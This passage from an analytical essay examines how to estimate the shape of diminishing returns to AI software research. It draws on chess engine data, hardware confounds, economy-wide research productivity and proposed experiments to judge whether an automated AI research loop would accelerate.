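The start and end of the record aren't enough to choose between these paths, yet the choice determines whether a loop starting in 2022 would accelerate at all. It also affects how to read the familiar 1.4, which is an average over the decade. A forecaster who believes the decline was a straight line should lower it to about 1.2 for 2022, before adjusting for the years until ASARA.

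Shorter records are even less informative. Over 2 OOMs of progress out of 13, r falls by only 15% under the straight line and by about 3% under the growth penalty if p is 0.3. Forethought's range for r0, from 0.4 to 3.6, spans a factor of nine, so an error in the starting value can easily hide a 15% decline.

### Comparing early and late periods

Researchers could instead estimate r separately for the early and late parts of a record. In the table of fields, only chess has enough measurements to try this. Stockfish became roughly 120 times as efficient over the period, a gain of about 2 OOMs. If its ceiling was also 13 OOMs above the start and r declined in a straight line, r would be about 8% (0.07) lower in the second half of the record than in the first. The standard error on that difference would be about 0.3, because each half contains only half the data. Detecting the decline reliably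 would take around 80 times as much data of the same quality. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and a jump like that can easily hide a gradual decline.

The naive ratio can fall even when r is constant. If efficiency starts out growing faster than research input can sustain, its growth slows until the ratio of the two growth rates reaches r. With the values fitted to Stockfish, most of this adjustment takes more than a decade, which is about as long as the record. A researcher who saw the ratio fall from 3 to 2 might mistake this adjustment for declining returns.

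Miscounting researchers can hide a real decline in returns. In a young field, the number of specialists grows from almost nothing, much faster than the wider group whose work also helps. Estimates of r based on specialists are therefore too low at first, and the error shrinks as the field matures. AI labour creates a newer version of this problem. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anyone who counts only human staff will mistake the work of those systems for higher returns, so r may appear to rise just when researchers start looking for a fall.

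Computer chips are one rough comparison. Eth and Davidson cite returns of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Returns may have fallen, but the later figure covers only one type of chip, and Eth and Davidson warn that both figures may be somewhat too high.

### How growing hardware hides a decline

Forethought lowers its estimate of r for fixed hardware partly because some past gains may have come from algorithms that work only at larger scales. According to Epoch AI, the similarly rapid improvement of hardware and software also suggests this. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it uses little.

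This matters more for the shape than for the level. Suppose returns (r) at any fixed scale of hardware fall in a straight line, but every OOM of software progress comes with enough new hardware to raise the reachable ceiling by an OOM. The distance to the ceiling then stays the same, so researchers measure a constant r. If the hardware stops growing, r starts to fall at once. A flat historical record would therefore be weak evidence that returns stay constant in a software-only loop.

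Researchers could look for this effect by comparing progress at a fixed capability, where reaching the same performance takes less and less compute, with progress at the frontier, where they use more and more. If r fell at a fixed capability but not at the frontier, new hardware would be a likely explanation for the difference. If r fell in both, the decline would probably be more general.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If the 100-fold gain in three years that Forethought cites for GPT-2-level models fell within the same period, the other four years added only a factor of seven, even though the field was growing quickly. That would be a sharp slowdown, but the two figures may come from different tests. Even a real slowdown might not carry over to the loop. GPT-2 is small by today's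 standards, and the compute needed to reproduce it may already be near its minimum. Software that uses a large, fixed stock of chips to reach new capabilities may have much more room to improve.

### What other fields can show

If returns to software research move towards those in other fields, r could fall a long way. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the US economy, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 from the same data.

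However, the evidence behind the US figure is weaker than 67 years of data would suggest. Research and productivity both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so the data help separate p from β only about as much as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity.

A field that has already reached its ceiling would be more useful, because it would show the whole path of r. Some classes of algorithm may have reached theirs. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many classes over several decades, in which close to half saw basically no efficiency gains on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in under a year on average. For classes where theorists have proved how fast the best possible algorithm can be, researchers could check whether r fell steadily as algorithms approached that limit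 or barely fell until the end. Algorithms in these classes tend to improve in a few large steps, so researchers would have to average over many classes to see the trend.

### Experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from historical statistics and would now learn more from experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. The result would show how much a shortage of compute holds research back, which affects the level of r on fixed hardware. The experiment would provide evidence about shape only if the budgets covered a wide range. Researchers could then see whether extra labour adds less and less as it outgrows compute, which is one possible cause of an early decline.

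They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which bears more directly on the shape. If small runs are a reliable guide, a fixed stock of chips can keep running useful experiments as software gets more efficient, and returns need not fall early. If many improvements show up only at the largest scale, the historical r has depended on growing hardware and could drop soon after the hardware stops growing. This is hard to test at frontier scale because it takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

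Another proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better training data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data. If data explains most of the gains, r will hold up only as long as AI systems can keep producing better data. The experiment would identify a possible cause of decline, but not when the decline would start.

None of these experiments follows r across several OOMs. In a more direct test, which goes beyond their proposals, experimenters would freeze the hardware for a small training task, let AI agents improve the software over many rounds, and record how much work the agents did. Suppose r starts at 1.4 and the ceiling is 13 OOMs away. To gain 2 OOMs, total research on the task would have to grow 27-fold if returns are constant, 36-fold if they fall in a straight line and 70-fold under the cubic rule. An early decline would be easy to spot.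 Telling a straight line from constant returns would require measuring research effort to within about a third, which is more realistic in a controlled test than in a count of published authors. The experimenters would also need to know r at the start, and a small task might have a much closer ceiling than frontier AI.

### The evidence in 2026

Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they stress that the data are limited and the models are simplified. They project that progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, using a p of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields. At those values the pace rises tenfold after 8.5 doublings of software, or 2.6 OOMs, compared with the 7 to 20 OOMs calculated earlier for Forethought's p of 0.3. It is hard to tell from the historical data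 which p is right, since Erdil and colleagues' 90% range for p in image recognition runs from 0.3 to 6.

The projection also depends on the shape. If r started at the same 1.39 and fell in a straight line to a ceiling 11 OOMs away, acceleration would end after 3.1 OOMs. The pace would peak at less than five times its starting level, even with p at 1.40.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour or compute. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that such acceleration would require a one-point rise in the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI tools help engineers suggest a gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising. In a note about the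 work for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose". They say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The 9% and the 15% describe the present, but changes in them could reveal a decline in returns. The 15% threshold rises with β. In the falling-returns form, β doubles by the time software is halfway to the ceiling, which would push the threshold to roughly 30%. AI systems could therefore keep getting more useful to researchers while the loop came no closer to sustaining itself, and anyone who tracked only their usefulness would miss this.

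AI companies hold most of the data needed to track the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report similar figures to governments and auditors. A single release would improve estimates of the level of r, but to learn the shape of its decline, researchers would need the same measurements every year, with AI labour counted as an input.

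If none of this settles the question before ASARA arrives, the loop itself will provide evidence, though perhaps late. In the benchmark run with r0 at 2.4, after 3 OOMs of progress each doubling takes 3.9 days if returns fall in a straight line and 3.4 days if they are constant. The gap is small, and by then, on day 72, software is already a thousand times as efficient as at the start. With r0 at 1.2, the shape shows sooner. After 3 OOMs, doublings take 10.4 days and are getting longer if returns fall in a straight line, but take 8.1 days and are still getting shorter if returns are constant.
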